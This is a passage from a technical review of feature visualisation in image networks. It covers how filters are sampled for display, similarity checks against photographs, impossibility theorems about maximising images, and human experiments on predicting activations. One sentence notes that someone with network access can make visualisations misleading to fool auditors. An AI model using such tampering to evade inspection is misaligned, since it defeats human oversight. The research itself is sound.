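The experts mostly agreed on atlas images when the categories were broad, but hardly at all when they were fine. They also agreed less on real images of the finer types, so the atlas method explains only part of the disagreement. The researchers chose layer 14 of 24 after inspecting every layer, and a less favourable layer might have given lower agreement. The network is a transformer, so the results are only a rough guide to atlases of convolutional layers. Even where the experts agreed, their interpretation may not match what the network uses.

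### How studies choose the filters they show

Many applied studies use none of these methods and describe a layer from a few filters. In *Deep learning in head & neck cancer outcome prediction*, Diamant, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict from CT scans whether a patient's cancer would spread. The article shows images for four of the 128 filters in the final convolutional block and presents an analysis of 64, chosen from those whose searches had converged.

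Diamant and colleagues concede that people can't currently interpret the four images directly, so they calculated 94 texture statistics for each synthetic image. Many images had extreme values of three statistics that an earlier study had used to predict the spread of cancer, and the researchers concluded that the filters explicitly recognise these features.

Using only the converged filters could affect this conclusion. The search may converge quickly for a filter that detects a plain texture but remain unfinished for one that combines several patterns, which would make the block look simpler than it is. If, hypothetically, 16 of the 64 selected filters had a high value of some statistic, that would be 25% of the sample, but the share in the whole block could be anywhere from 12.5%, if none of the other 64 did, to 62.5%, if all of them did.

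The study also scaled each statistic across the filters, so some filters would score highest whatever the network had learned. Images made in the same way from an untrained network would have shown whether the peaks were unusual.

In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), by contrast, visualised only a few filters from each layer. Their network counts bacterial colonies and has four convolutional layers with 20, 50, 100 and 200 filters. "To simplify analysis", they visualised the first and second filters of each layer, with eight images per filter, and added the third to sixth in an appendix. Because the order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, this is nearly as good as picking them at random, and it rules out choosing filters for how their images look.

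The researchers found that the images gave little insight overall, although one filter in the last layer seemed to respond to red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. They left feature visualisation out of their next experiment. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about whole layers. The main text covers 8 of 370 filters and the appendix brings the total to 24, including only six of the 200 in the last layer. If 20 of those 200 were clearly readable, a random sample of six would miss all of them about 53% of the time.

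Choosing filters for clarity produces a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose 13 of a block's 128 filters have readable images. Four filters drawn at random would all have readable images about once in 15,000 draws, but anyone who looks through the full set can find four in a few minutes. A reader who sees only those four will naturally assume the rest are similar.

A few clear examples can still prove that such filters exist. In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020) show filters whose activation maps highlight the whole tumour, the swelling around it, or white and grey matter. They measure the overlap with expert labels for some concepts and rely on visual inspection for others. This is reasonable evidence that some filters specialise, but it doesn't establish how many do, and a reader needs to know that before accepting that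 a network is organised around human concepts.

Some researchers disclose that they selected their examples. *Feature Visualization* labels its random directions as hand-picked for interpretability, and in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* Carloni explains that he chose common, easily recognisable classes. Readers of these disclosures know to be cautious, but they can't work out from them how typical the examples are.

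Researchers who combine the images of many filters have to report how they sampled the filters, and ideally they should fix the sampling rule before they see any images. Showing every filter is best, and a random sample is next best. An explicit ranking is also reproducible, though it may not be neutral. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for browsing a layer's activations, can sort channels by their variance, by how far apart they place different classes, or by their weights from the previous layer. If the tool computed variance from raw values, multiplying a filter's output by ten would raise its variance a hundredfold and could move it to the top of the list, even though the next layer can cancel the change.

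The report should also give the share of filters whose images nobody could interpret, and count failed searches separately rather than leave them out. This figure would be more credible if two people labelled the images independently, without knowing what result the researchers hope for. Naming the exact activations also helps, since "the last block" could mean Pre or Post.

An average score should be reported with a measure of spread. Suppose readers rate the images from two blocks on a scale from 0 to 1, and both blocks average 0.5. In one block, every image scores close to 0.5, so all of them are vaguely suggestive. In the other, half score 1 and half score 0, so an auditor could use the clear images as starting points and would know which filters need another method.

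## Whether synthetic images show how photographs are processed

People mostly use feature visualisations to learn how a network handles photographs. Even a clear, repeatable image can mislead them if it excites the unit by a different route from the one photographs take. For instance, a classifier might recognise cats in photographs by their ears and paws, while the image that most excites its "cat" output consists mainly of fur-like texture. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues measured how closely the two routes agree in one network. They also proved that the extremes of a function reveal little about the rest of it.

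### Comparing activations layer by layer

The measurement uses output units of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Output units are convenient to test because we know what they should respond to. If the visualisation of the "cat" output shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same channels in earlier layers as those photographs do.

To compare two images at a given layer, Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each activation with its rank among all the activations that the image produces in the layer. If there are no ties, the correlation is

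ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of activations and d is the difference between an activation's ranks for the two images. The result is 1 if the order is the same for both images, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order counts, so a visualisation doesn't lose marks for producing much larger activations than a photograph, as visualisations usually do.

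As with repeated runs, these correlations need a baseline, and Geirhos and colleagues calculated two for each layer. S is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and D is the average between photographs of different classes. If V is the average correlation between photographs of a class and visualisations of that class, the normalised score is

(V − D) / (S − D).

A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. Here is an invented layer with five activations:

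| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with first cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 8, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | – |
| Second cat photograph | 6, 7, 3, 0, 1 | 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 1, 4, 3, 6, 0 | 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | 0.1 |
| Visualisation of "cat" | 30, 10, 60, 50, 0 | 3, 2, 5, 4, 1 | 0.2 |

The visualisation scores (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.14.

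The real network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest produces 802,816 activations per image. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years. Instead, they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and compared a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs the network had misclassified.

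The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, activations from photographs of cats were as similar to those from photographs of flowers or pizza as to those from cat visualisations. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern.

Low similarity scores in the earliest layers are not a great concern, because a visualisation can show the right object even if its edges and colours differ from a photograph's. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that visualisations should at least be processed like photographs in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had described channels for object parts and more complex concepts.

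The rise near the end is weaker evidence for the visualisations than it looks. The search maximises the output, and the last layers feed directly into it. An image that strongly activates the "cat" output must therefore produce suitable activations in those layers, whatever happens in the earlier ones.

### What else could lower the score

The scores may be low because visualisations are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from classes that ImageNet lacks. In both datasets, activations were still much more similar between photographs of the same class than between photographs and visualisations, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that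 an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the low scores, although visualisations may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

This control could be more direct, because it compares two unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original test compares a familiar kind of image with an unfamiliar kind. Two pencil drawings of cats might produce activations that are similar to each other but not to those produced by a photograph of a cat. Comparing photographs with drawings, or with heavily blurred photographs, would show whether a score near 0 is specific to feature visualisations.

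Theory suggests that visualisations will be very unusual. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that activation maximisation looks for a peak, and that peaks tend to be atypical. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every sequence anyone sees will have about 600 heads. Similarly, an image with every favourable feature at full strength may be unlike any photograph that excites the unit. This would explain why the routes differ, but it wouldn't make the visualisation a better guide to photographs.

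The position of a pattern may also matter. The correlation covers every channel at every position, so a cat's ear in the top left corner doesn't match one in the centre. In the shifted bar example from the earlier comparison of similarity measures, the bar filter responds equally to 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 and 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1, but the correlation over all 14 values in the darkening and brightening maps is −0.17 because none of the active positions coincide.

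This problem also affects photographs of the same class, so it lowers both S and V. But it may lower V more, because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while a visualisation often scatters pieces of it over the canvas. Position also matters less towards the end of the network, where the maps are smaller, and this could account for part of the rise. One could test this by averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation.

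In early layers, the normalised score is sensitive to small changes in V because S and D are close together. If S is 0.12 and D is 0.10, a V of 0.11 gives a score of 0.5, and a V of 0.09 gives −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where the baselines were less than 0.01 apart and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. They note that the shaded band around the curve shows the spread of nearby values, not statistical significance. The curve's general shape is therefore more reliable than its value at any particular layer.

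### What a high or low score would prove

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit in that network might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The visualisation would pass the check because it activates the same channels as the photographs, and people would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

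The same example suggests that a visualisation doesn't have to pass the check to be correct, either. Suppose the preceding layer has one channel for cows and one for grass, and each photograph activates both at strength 1. The misleading image of a cow on grass produces (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the photographs. A correct image of grass alone produces (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.71. The correct image scores lower because separating the cause of a response from its usual surroundings leaves out some of what the photographs contain.

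A channel can be active without affecting the target unit. *VITAL* gives an example from a ResNet-50, in which one channel responds strongly to an animal's background although only the ear is relevant to the target unit. Geirhos and colleagues call their result evidence of different processing paths, but they measured the similarity of all activations, including those that don't affect the target unit. Weighting each activation by its influence on that unit would make the measurement closer to a comparison of processing paths.

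Even so, missing backgrounds probably can't explain scores as low as 0. An image of only a cat's ears and paws should still activate the channels for ears and paws more than a photograph of a pizza does. A score near 0 in the middle layers means that the visualisation lacks these features, has them in the wrong places, or produces so much other activity that they hardly affect the ranking. In all three cases, feeding the network the visualisation would reveal little about what happens in those layers when it processes a photograph of a cat. The data support this narrower conclusion better than the paper's claim that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process photographs.

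### Hidden filters, other networks and newer methods

The finding about the first two thirds of the network concerns only visualisations of output units and the activations they produce in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues did not test visualisations of the filters in those layers. A filter in the third layer has only two layers before it, so there are fewer places where the synthetic image's activations can differ from those of photographs. The image for such a filter could be a much better guide to how photographs are processed than the image for an output unit, but the published curve doesn't show whether it is.

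To run the check on a hidden filter, one could replace the class with the photographs that excite the filter most, and use randomly chosen photographs for the lower baseline. This should work for a filter that detects one thing. For a polysemantic filter, the top photographs might show both cats and cars, which produce quite different activations in earlier layers. The upper baseline would then fall towards the lower one, and the score would become unstable. Grouping the photographs first, as the methods for finding facets do, would give a separate baseline for each group.

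Geirhos and colleagues recommend the layer-by-layer check for every new visualisation method, but no later paper appears to have run it on a newer method or on hidden filters. The check would have limited value for *VITAL*, which makes the image's activations in intermediate layers match those of photographs, so a good score would partly result from the method's design. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that top-ranked photographs would also pass almost by definition.

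However, *VITAL* includes two related tests of the older approach, which searches for an image by adjusting Fourier waves. The first feeds the finished visualisations of output units back into the classifier, which should assign each one to its target class if the visualisations work as intended.

| Network | Images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16% |
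| ConvNeXt-base | 60% |

The differences are large enough to make it risky to generalise from Inception-V1 to other convolutional networks. The settings matter just as much. Increasing the canvas from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side reduced the figure for ResNet-50 to 3%. In a two-dimensional map of ResNet-50's activations just before the output, photographs of five dog breeds formed five separate groups, while the Fourier visualisations of all five breeds fell on a single spot away from any photograph. Such maps distort distances, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that visualisations generally come to resemble photographs in the last layers.

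The second test covers 90 hidden neurons in the same network. It compares each neuron's response to its visualisations with its response to the 50 photographs that excite it most. The result is an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen visualisation excites the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from the 50. The average for the Fourier images was only 0.31, which is surprising because they are supposed to maximise the response. One possible reason is that during the search the network was given random crops of the image enlarged to full size, so patterns that worked well at that scale may have been too small when it was given the whole image.

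These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so there was less incentive to find the best settings for the old one. The tests also measure only how strongly the visualisations excite a unit or which class the network assigns them, not what happens in the layers in between.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

The check leaves open whether a better search could make feature visualisations reliable. Geirhos and colleagues approached this by assuming a perfect search. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and returns a response between 0 and 1. The feature visualisation then provides four pieces of information:

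Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

Feature visualisation is assumed here to provide an image that gives the filter's lowest response, an image that gives its highest, and the values of both responses. This is more than it provides in practice, where the search may stop at a local maximum and people often see only the image meant to give the highest response.

A decoder is any rule that turns these four pieces of information into a prediction of f(x) for every image x. It can be a formula, a program or a person who studies the two pictures. The theory doesn't restrict the decoder, so the results apply to experts as much as to beginners.

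Proposition 1 describes a baseline decoder that always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest responses. Its error is at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. For a unit whose responses run from 0 to 1, it always predicts 0.5 and is wrong by at most 0.5. Under the theory, a visualisation is useful if it guarantees a better prediction than this decoder does.

Synthetic images might not show how a filter processes photographs, because different functions can have the same visualisations. For x between 0 and 1, for example, the functions x⁹ and x^(1/9) both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical.

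| x | x⁹ | x^(1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the two functions equal about 0.002 and 0.93, so the best single prediction is about 0.46, which is wrong by about 0.46 either way. A decoder that only has to decide whether the response is nearer to the maximum or the minimum does no better, because the functions lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for every x from about 0.002 to 0.926. With more extreme powers, such as x⁹⁹ and x^(1/99), the best prediction at x = 0.5 is hardly better than that of a decoder that always predicts 0.5.

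If x is the contrast of a filter's preferred pattern, the first function describes a filter that responds only when the pattern is nearly at full contrast, and the second describes one that responds even when the pattern is very faint. The bar filter can be changed in a similar way by multiplying its weights by ten and setting its bias to −19. Its best image is still the full-contrast bar, and its highest response is still 1. But for a bar at 80% contrast, where the darkening and brightening steps add up to 1.6, the original filter gives 0.6 and the altered one gives 0. A reader couldn't tell the two filters apart from the visualisation alone.

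Theorem 1 generalises this to any decoder and any function f in certain broad classes. There is always another function f′ in the same class, with the same visualisation, for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No decoder can therefore guarantee a smaller error than one that always guesses the middle of the range. Theorem 2 gives the equivalent result for the easier task of picking the nearer extreme. Unless f is constant, there is an f′ with the same visualisation and an image for which the decoder picks the wrong extreme.

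The proof uses functions made of straight lines. With the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, they are

f₁(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and f₂(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x).

One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while another climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 they differ by 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function is a neural network with a single ReLU, so the result doesn't require complicated functions. Each is flat over half of its inputs, so the first has many minima and the second has many maxima, but x⁹ and x^(1/9) show that the problem remains when the minimum and maximum are both unique.

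### Which assumptions would help

Someone who knows more about the unit can rule out some of the functions that share its visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues considered a series of such assumptions about the unit. In the table, "no" means that the extremes can't guarantee a correct answer, or one as accurate as the reader might want.

| What one knows about the function | Can one predict its value? | Can one tell which extreme is nearer? |
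|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to fit some data | No | No |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L (Lipschitz) | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No |
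| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some of the negative results are milder, such as the one for convex functions, where the error that no decoder can rule out falls from half the range to a quarter.

Assuming a limit L on the rate of change can narrow the range of possible responses. Suppose again that f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, f must be a straight line. If L is 1.2, the response at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Once L reaches 2, the response there can be anything from 0 to 1, because f₁ and f₂ both qualify.

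For images, L limits how much the response can change when every pixel changes by a small amount. Adversarial examples show that tiny changes can have large effects on ordinary classifiers, so L is probably far above 2 for these networks. Adversarially trained networks are more robust to such changes, and this robustness is associated with a lower L, which is a theoretical reason to expect their visualisations to be more informative. However, their L may still be too high for the guarantee to apply.

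The result for affine functions with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising, because a first-layer filter without its ReLU is affine. For example, two filters might each take two pixels as input, with filter A computing 0.9p₁ − 0.1p₂ + 0.1 and filter B computing 0.1p₁ − 0.9p₂ + 0.9.

| Pixels | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| White, black | 1 | 1 |
| Black, white | 0 | 0 |
| White, white | 0.9 | 0.1 |
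| Black, black | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Two filters can give their highest and lowest responses to the same images, even if one mostly detects a bright first pixel and the other mostly detects a dark second one. A search for the maximum pushes each pixel all the way to black or white, however small its weight, so the resulting image doesn't show the relative sizes of the weights.

A regulariser can restore this information. With a strong enough L2 penalty, measured from mid-grey, the best image for A has a much brighter first pixel and a very slightly darker second one, and the reverse is true for B. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make affine functions predictable in this way. Regularisers can hide what a filter does, as the earlier sections showed, but they can also reveal the relative importance of different parts of the image. The impossibility results concern an unregularised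 search, so they don't necessarily apply to every published image.

### Whether the worst case is typical

One could object that these theorems only describe the worst case. They guarantee that every unit has a misleading counterpart with the same visualisation, but they don't show that training ever produces it. If nearly all trained filters behaved like the bar filter and almost none like its altered version, people could learn to interpret the images well enough in practice.

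Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family. But they concede that the training data may make some of these functions much more likely than others. Working out how likely would require knowing which functions ordinary training tends to produce, which they leave as an open problem.

The row for trained networks is a weaker answer to the objection than its label suggests. It covers any network that is the best possible fit to some set of data, and the data in the proof are chosen to suit the function. For example, f₁ becomes the best fit if the training examples are labelled with probabilities taken from f₁. A filter in a real classifier has to be useful for one particular collection of photographs. This restriction rules out many functions, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

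The theorems also allow the mistake to occur on any possible image, including random static, so a decoder could be right about every photograph ever taken and still fail by this standard. Geirhos and colleagues state that other measures of error would give the same results up to a constant. That isn't true of functions in general, since two functions can differ greatly at one point and agree almost everywhere else. In the example above, though, x⁹ and x^(1/9) differ by 0.8 on average over the whole interval, so any decoder must have an average error of at least 0.4 for one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether two real filters with the same visualisation would disagree so widely on photographs.

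People have some success at interpreting visualisations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports reasonably high performance across most layers when participants matched images to hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theory, because a decoder can happen to suit a particular unit. They add that an observer who does better than chance on one function must do worse on another. But this matters in practice only if a network contains both functions, and nobody knows how often that happens with trained filters.

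Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with full access to a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. An auditor therefore has more reason to worry about such tampering than a researcher who trained the network and is looking for ideas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods.

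One prediction of the theory, that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, could be tested on ordinary filters. The test used 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier study had measured how well people could tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. For each unit, it started 20 searches from the photographs that activated the unit most and measured the angle between successive gradients. These angles stay small if the unit is nearly linear in that region, because the gradient barely changes direction.

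Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). Including more of the 512 steps weakened the relationship. A second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, showed no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). Because the researchers tried two measures and many path lengths, the one clear result could be partly luck, and they call the evidence very preliminary. If the result holds up, a calculation that takes little computing power could indicate in advance which filters have images that people are likely to read correctly.

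## Whether the images help people predict a filter's response

Theory alone can't show how often the images of trained filters mislead people, so researchers have run experiments. In most of them, a participant studies images that represent one unit and then picks which of two photographs activates that unit more. Guessing is right half the time, so a score above 50% suggests that the images are useful, provided that people score lower without them.

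### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on hidden units, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, and each unit was a whole channel, averaged over its positions. In the main version of the task, a trial had three steps:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it least.
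2. Between them are two new photographs, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the channel more, gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer.

The reference images were either natural examples or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Some trials had no reference images.

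The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 channels, 36 chosen at random and nine hand-picked for clear images. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural examples, but close to 50% with no reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with natural examples than with synthetic images.

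This result surprised the researchers, who had included the natural examples only as a simple baseline. The natural references arguably had an unfair advantage because the test photographs were natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need explanations of how units behave on natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, but participants can predict correctly without understanding what the channel detects. If all nine references show dogs and only one test photograph does, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, ears or grass.

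The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 randomly chosen channels. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| References | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest image only | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |

The top row matters most to readers of research papers, which often print a single image per filter. If people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 64% then means people knew the answer from one synthetic image in only 28% of trials.

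With the full set of references, the score for synthetic images fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% in the second, while the score for natural examples barely changed. The nine hand-picked channels in the first experiment can't explain the whole drop, because if the 36 random channels had also averaged 72%, the hand-picked ones would have needed to score more than 100%. Lay participants did about as well as experts, so the most likely explanation is that the second set of channels happened to be harder to predict from synthetic images.

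Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-picked and random channels, and concluded that selective publication is a minor concern. But they tested only nine hand-picked channels, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also measured how well people predict responses, whereas authors may choose images because they are attractive or easy to name.

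People's impressions of the images varied more than their scores. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated how well the synthetic images explained a channel's natural examples, and their ratings averaged near zero but differed widely. A few found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and couldn't say how.

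### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to separate causes from their usual surroundings, but matching photographs to references doesn't test this. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that does, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

The experiment started with a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet channel. A computer covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels a side, trying every position and keeping the copies with the highest and lowest remaining responses. The participant had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. If the channel detects fur and the photograph shows a dog on grass, covering the fur should reduce the response far more than covering the grass. Both copies come from the same photograph, so participants can no longer find the right answer just by recognising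 a dog.

The experiment used 18 channels and five sets of reference images. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition, and each person did 18 main trials.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine natural examples | 66–67% |
| Five natural examples and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Natural examples with everything blurred except the most important patch | 66–67% |

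Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so careless answers can't explain the low scores.

People scored 60% without references because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. People who saw the synthetic images scored only about four percentage points higher than these two rules, which ignore the channel.

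People did equally well with natural examples and synthetic images, which is evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a better grasp of causes. If the claim were true, natural examples should have helped less here, because they show the fur and the grass together. The mixed condition doesn't show whether the two kinds of image work better together, because it replaced four of the nine natural examples with synthetic images instead of adding synthetic images to all nine.

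Some of the difficulty came from the test images rather than the references. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the important pattern, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied more between channels than between kinds of reference. It was high for a few channels, but for one it was clearly below 50%, which means people were systematically misled. The experiment used 18 channels from one network, so the average could change noticeably with other channels.

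### Nine networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and the method for making synthetic images was tuned on it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether newer and larger networks are easier to understand. They again asked participants to choose between two photographs, using 84 random units from each of nine networks, including several ResNets, a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. As before, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. Each unit was judged by 30 people in each condition.

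With natural examples, people scored about 80% on every network. They scored lower with synthetic images on all seven networks where the study tested both. The study didn't test synthetic images on the vision transformers because the researchers thought the existing method for making them for those networks was hard to justify.

Synthetic images worked better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, which is consistent with the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks. Only GoogLeNet had a comparable score with synthetic images. Natural examples were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network.

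A failure to find images that strongly excite the unit can't explain these scores. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set up the procedure so that the synthetic images excited a unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Many of the synthetic images in the *VITAL* paper's test did not.

The diversity term may also have made the images harder to read. For each unit, the researchers used the strongest term that still gave high activations. Such a term can add patterns that the unit ignores, as the earlier example of the max unit showed. Repeating the experiment with weaker diversity terms would show how much this lowered the scores.

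Participants also had more trouble judging when they were right if they saw synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct than unsure ones for almost every network with natural examples, but for two networks at most with synthetic images. An auditor who feels sure about a synthetic image may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who is guessing.

### Photographs that excite the unit less

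The results so far come from an easy task, in which each trial compared a photograph from the very top of a unit's ranking with one from the very bottom. The researchers chose these extremes to measure the best that people could do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then ran a harder version of the task for two of their networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept the same references but used less extreme test photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

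Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthetic images. It also fell sharply with natural examples, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test synthetic images at those percentiles because accuracy with them could hardly fall further.

In the easy task, the strong test photographs ranked roughly 190th out of about 1.2 million. If activations followed a bell curve, they would lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for a photograph at the 99th percentile. Using photographs at the 99th and 1st percentiles instead would shrink the gap between the strong and weak photographs from 7.2 standard deviations to 4.7. That gap is still large, but the synthetic images hardly helped people to see it.

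One possible explanation is that less extreme photographs excite the unit through a different pattern, which the references don't show. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel consider this unlikely, because the distribution of activations has a single peak and a smooth tail. But two patterns of varying strength can easily produce a smooth curve. A polysemantic unit could have photographs of dogs at the top of its ranking and a mixture of dogs and cars further down, with no visible gap in the distribution.

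Either way, this result casts the most doubt on using the images to learn how a filter usually behaves. About 12,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 99th percentile, and the synthetic images seem to represent only the most extreme of them. However, the evidence comes from only two networks with closely related designs. Keeping only the units that were easiest to interpret would not avoid the problem, at least with natural examples, because the scores of units that did well on the easy task often fell as much as those of the others when the task became harder.

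### Worse than natural examples, or useless

Comparing synthetic images with natural examples shows which to use when both are available, but not whether synthetic images are worth having at all. For that, one has to compare them with no images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

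The next table applies this definition to the two studies that included trials without references.

| Task | No images | Gain from synthetic images | Gain from natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extreme photographs (ten experts) | About 50% | About 32 points | About 42 points |
| Two covered copies of one photograph | 60% | 7 points | 6–7 points |

On the first task, synthetic images are less helpful than natural examples but still clearly useful. On the second, they are as helpful as natural examples, but neither helps much. For photographs at the 99th percentile, no condition tested people without either kind of image. If people would have scored 50% in that condition, the gain from synthetic images was close to zero.

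Synthetic images therefore help people predict activations for some photographs but not others. The gain on extreme photographs may be enough for someone who wants a first guess about a filter, especially if they have no suitable dataset to search, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know how the filter will respond to an ordinary photograph.

Predicting activations is also only one possible use of the images. Borowski and colleagues point out that their task can't show whether the images help people compare networks, for example. For debugging, the 2026 survey proposes measuring how much more often people fix an error when they have the explanation. None of the experiments described here measured that.

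### Which units the averages describe

Scores vary widely between units, so an average of 80% does not mean that a given image works 80% of the time. In a pilot study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between units' scores. With 84 units, the average for a network is accurate to within about three points, but the score for any single unit is much less certain. If 30 people judge a unit and 80% of them choose correctly, the true figure could be between about 66% and 94%.

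How the researchers drew the sample also affects the average. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so a layer with 64 channels counted as much as one with 512. If people scored 70% on the small layer and 90% on the large one, this method would give an average of 80%, while the average over all 576 channels would be about 88%. Both averages are valid, but the researchers' method describes a typical layer rather than a typical channel. They also left out the first convolutional layers, whose weights people can inspect directly. They included normalisation layers and the outputs of skip connections, so some of their "units" are not the direct output of a single filter.

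Testing every unit would remove the sampling problem, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

### A program in place of the human judge

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. For their Machine Interpretability Score, a program does the same task by comparing images with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to agree with human judgements.

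Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph q, the program calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between q and the images in E. It then works out how much closer q is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the photograph that really excites the unit and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

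p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

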